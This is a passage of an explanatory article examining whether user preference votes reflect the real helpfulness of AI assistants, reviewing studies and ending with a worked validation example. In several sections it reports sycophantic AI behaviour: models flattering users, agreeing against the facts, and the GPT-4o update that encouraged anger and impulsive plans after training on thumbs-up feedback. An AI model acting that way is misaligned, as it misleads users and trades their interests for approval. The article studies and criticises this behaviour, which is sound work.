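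$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.39 - 0.29)}} \approx 0.52$$

The researchers also estimate that 16 per cent of users put no weight on accuracy at all. This figure comes from a fitted curve, not a count of users, because the regression treats every vote as independent and doesn't track individual voters. It also assumes that no one prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well with 10 per cent of users mildly preferring them. Some of the apparent indifference may come from mistakes by the AI judge. When the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, a second judge agreed with the first on an estimated 81 per cent of responses. Some voters may also have had good reason to ignore accuracy, because it matters little for some requests, such as one for a limerick.

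### Programmers' preferences and their speed

An accurate answer can still be unhelpful. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured helpfulness directly by timing 243 programmers, most of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as possible. Some worked alone, some had an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed, and others had a chat window. The researchers tested seven models: autocomplete and chat versions of two CodeLlama models and GPT-3.5, and a chat version of GPT-4o.

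The researchers measured preference by how often participants accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat reply, not by having them vote on pairs. Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average.

| Model | Average time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% |
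| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% |

The larger CodeLlama saved people about a minute per task, but they used its output least and rated it the least helpful. Over half of the comments on its autocomplete version were complaints that it ignored the context, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two. These problems seem to have affected people's opinions of the model more than their work.

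Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not correlate with performance. The mismatch comes mostly from one model, so a stronger conclusion would be hard to justify.

GPT-3.5 ranked first on every measure in the table, but each group had only 25 to 39 people. GPT-3.5's time saving was the only statistically significant one, and the gap in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19). How long accepted code stayed in people's programs was more informative. Code from the two models that saved time stayed longer than code from the smaller CodeLlama.

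### Choosing a plan and then using one

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested pairwise preferences more directly. They had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, participants saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help more, or called a tie. The software then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and they had three minutes to find the answer with a calculator or a web search.

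Some participants were better at this than others, so the researchers couldn't just compare success rates. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's skill, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the item separates skilled people from unskilled ones. The plan with the lower $\beta$ counts as more helpful. The full version also accounts for how quickly people reached correct answers.

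Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52 per cent of maths questions and 56 per cent of trivia questions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. As a judge, GPT-4o did slightly better on maths, at 59 per cent, and about the same on trivia, at 56 per cent.

Part of this is noise in the measure of helpfulness, since only about seven people tried each plan. If 80 per cent of people would succeed with one plan and 60 per cent with the other, the better plan would come out ahead only about 71 per cent of the time after seven attempts at each, and the two would tie another 16 per cent of the time. But people also did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the plan they had rejected, and that result doesn't depend on deciding which plan was better.

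People tended to pick shorter plans and, on trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features were weak predictors of which maths plan would work, although short plans did help with trivia. Some faults appeared only when people used the plans. One plan for a trivia question was to look for the director Andrew Stanton's "biggest box office hit", and another was to look for his major films. People preferred the first, but searching for that phrase led five people to the wrong page. Two-thirds of the people using the first plan got the answer, compared with everyone using the second. A vote after trying a plan might therefore be a much better guide to its usefulness than a vote beforehand.

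### An assistant that disagrees

More recently, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be supportive, and one to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9 per cent of questions, the one with no special instructions on 59.6 per cent, and the most agreeable one on 8.7 per cent.

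Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and also found their assistant less trustworthy. Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two emails. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts.

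The people who rated the assistants never saw the factual questions, so the trial doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner. The emails were also easy enough that better feedback might have made little difference, and an AI model graded them. Still, Naveed and Fain found a clear difference in satisfaction but no detectable difference in the finished work, so choosing an assistant for these emails on satisfaction alone would not have measurably improved them.

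### Flattery and its later effects

People are most likely to like a response that doesn't benefit them when it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how average ratings differed when the AI was sycophantic.

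| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The comparison may overstate the effects of flattery. In the chats about real conflicts, the researchers told the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the differences in results combine the effect of agreement with the effect of hostility. Nobody knew who was at fault in those conflicts, and someone who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions but did not check whether they acted on them.

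*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) made a fairer comparison by adding a neutral AI that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

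The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it on personal topics, chosen so that uncritical support could do harm. People with the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards, so a vote after each conversation would have favoured the sycophantic AI. But the people who used it ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, and felt no better understood by other people. Social satisfaction wasn't one of the study's main outcomes.

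### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had run into this problem with ChatGPT. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real fault, but users can also favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish a test that separates the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

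Preferences then misled OpenAI a second time. Before the release, it gave the model to a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the metrics are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

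### What people upvote on their own

Even measuring which answers people like is hard, because they may like different ones when nobody has asked them to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that raters usually preferred AI answers to real ones from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They also studied the votes the real answers had received. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions, sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, and then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

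At higher target levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. On the real sites, answers with feeling and memorable language tended to get more votes, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A formula that predicted the target level of the AI answers failed to predict votes on the real ones, with correlations slightly below zero for all four model families. When the researchers rewrote the AI answers to explain less, they won 67.4 per cent of comparisons with real answers, up from 60.4 per cent for the originals.

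The models were wrong about what attracts votes, but raters still preferred even their unedited answers to the real ones in side-by-side comparisons. Site visitors and the study's raters were different people in different situations. A visitor scrolling past dozens of answers may vote for the one that stands out, while a rater comparing two answers may choose the more complete one. Neither choice shows that the answer was useful, and votes on these sites also depend on how many people see an answer.

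### Asking again later

One way to better measure whether a response helped someone is to ask them again after they have used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that does this. BITE asks users to rate a chatbot conversation about a subject such as travel or shopping, then checks for a related email, such as a booking confirmation. When one arrives, it shows the conversation again and asks whether the user would change the rating.

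Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, and accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

This study demonstrates a method more than it establishes a finding about chatbots, because it had only eight participants and most of their conversations were about homework. The fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five kinds of rating. The extension can't detect whether someone acted on the advice, because it only searches for emails that share enough words with the conversation. Asking people to reconsider may itself make them more critical, as one participant noticed. A control group asked the second question without a related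 event would help measure this effect.

Developers could use later judgements in training too. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of a response before asking for feedback on it. Models trained this way scored lower on immediate satisfaction than models trained with ordinary RLHF, but they were rated higher in hindsight and provided more benefit within the simulation.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode optimised for users' long-term well-being and judged by outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. The main practical difficulty is that these outcomes arrive late and are hard to trace to particular responses. The mode also risks being paternalistic, because somebody has to decide what counts as being better off. The researchers would let users choose between an assistant that carries out requests and a coach that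 challenges them, and would let them overrule the coach's objections.

### Why preferences are still worth collecting

Outsiders often misjudge what users want, even when they agree with each other. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), which covers an assistant for recipes and DIY, three annotators read users' conversations and estimated how satisfied the users had been. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.70 but with the users' own ratings at only 0.24.

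The same users' ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with how far they got in the task. This may be partly because single conversations are noisy, and someone may enjoy reading a recipe without cooking it. The correlation can be much higher when results are averaged for each model. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of voice assistants, the share of task steps that a model completed had a correlation of 0.87 with users' average satisfaction. The models differed widely, completing from about 30 to 68 per cent of steps, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Preferences may separate a capable model from a poor one but fail to separate two good ones.

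For many requests, there is nothing to measure except whether the user likes the answer. If someone wants a poem for a friend's birthday, what matters most is that they like it. Even someone asking for personal advice may mainly want to feel understood. Balepur and colleagues, despite their results, warn against optimising only for measured helpfulness, because people may not want to use what that produces.

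A preference is also better evidence of usefulness when the judge can see the finished work and knows what it is for. In GDPval, experts compared complete work products from their own occupations, much like a manager deciding whether to accept a report. They didn't have to guess how a plan would turn out, though they could still miss an error that a client would find later.

### Validating a preference result

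Suppose a company wants to give its staff an AI model for fixing spreadsheets, and model K has beaten model M in 60 per cent of comparisons. It can check whether K is also more useful as follows:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any results. Here it could be whether the spreadsheet gives the right totals within ten minutes.
2. Show each person a task with both responses, and record which they prefer and whether they think each one is correct.
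3. Give them one of the two responses at random, whatever they chose. Nobody should do the same task twice, because they would remember the solution.
4. Have a program or an expert check the result without knowing which model helped. An AI grader may share the voters' tastes, so people should check a sample of its grades.
5. Ask for the preference again after the task, and once more when any hidden errors have had time to surface. Contact everyone, since those who write in by themselves will mostly be people with complaints.

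With 400 people, the results might look like this:

| Response preferred beforehand | Succeeded with K's response | Succeeded with M's response |
|---|---|---|
| K's (240 people) | 84 of 120 | 84 of 120 |
| M's (160 people) | 48 of 80 | 60 of 80 |

K won 60 per cent of the votes, but more people succeeded with M's responses (72 per cent) than with K's (66 per cent). People who preferred K did equally well with either. If everyone used the response they preferred, about 72 per cent would succeed, the same as if everyone used M's.

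The margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 9 points, so the company can't conclude that M is better. It can fairly safely rule out that K raises the success rate by more than about 3 points, which may be enough for it to choose on price. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 people per model. The 400 votes already give K's win rate to within 5 points, which helps explain why companies collect so many votes and so few outcomes. A cheaper compromise is to run a trial like this once for each important kind of task, and repeat it when the company changes models or when a developer starts training on the votes.
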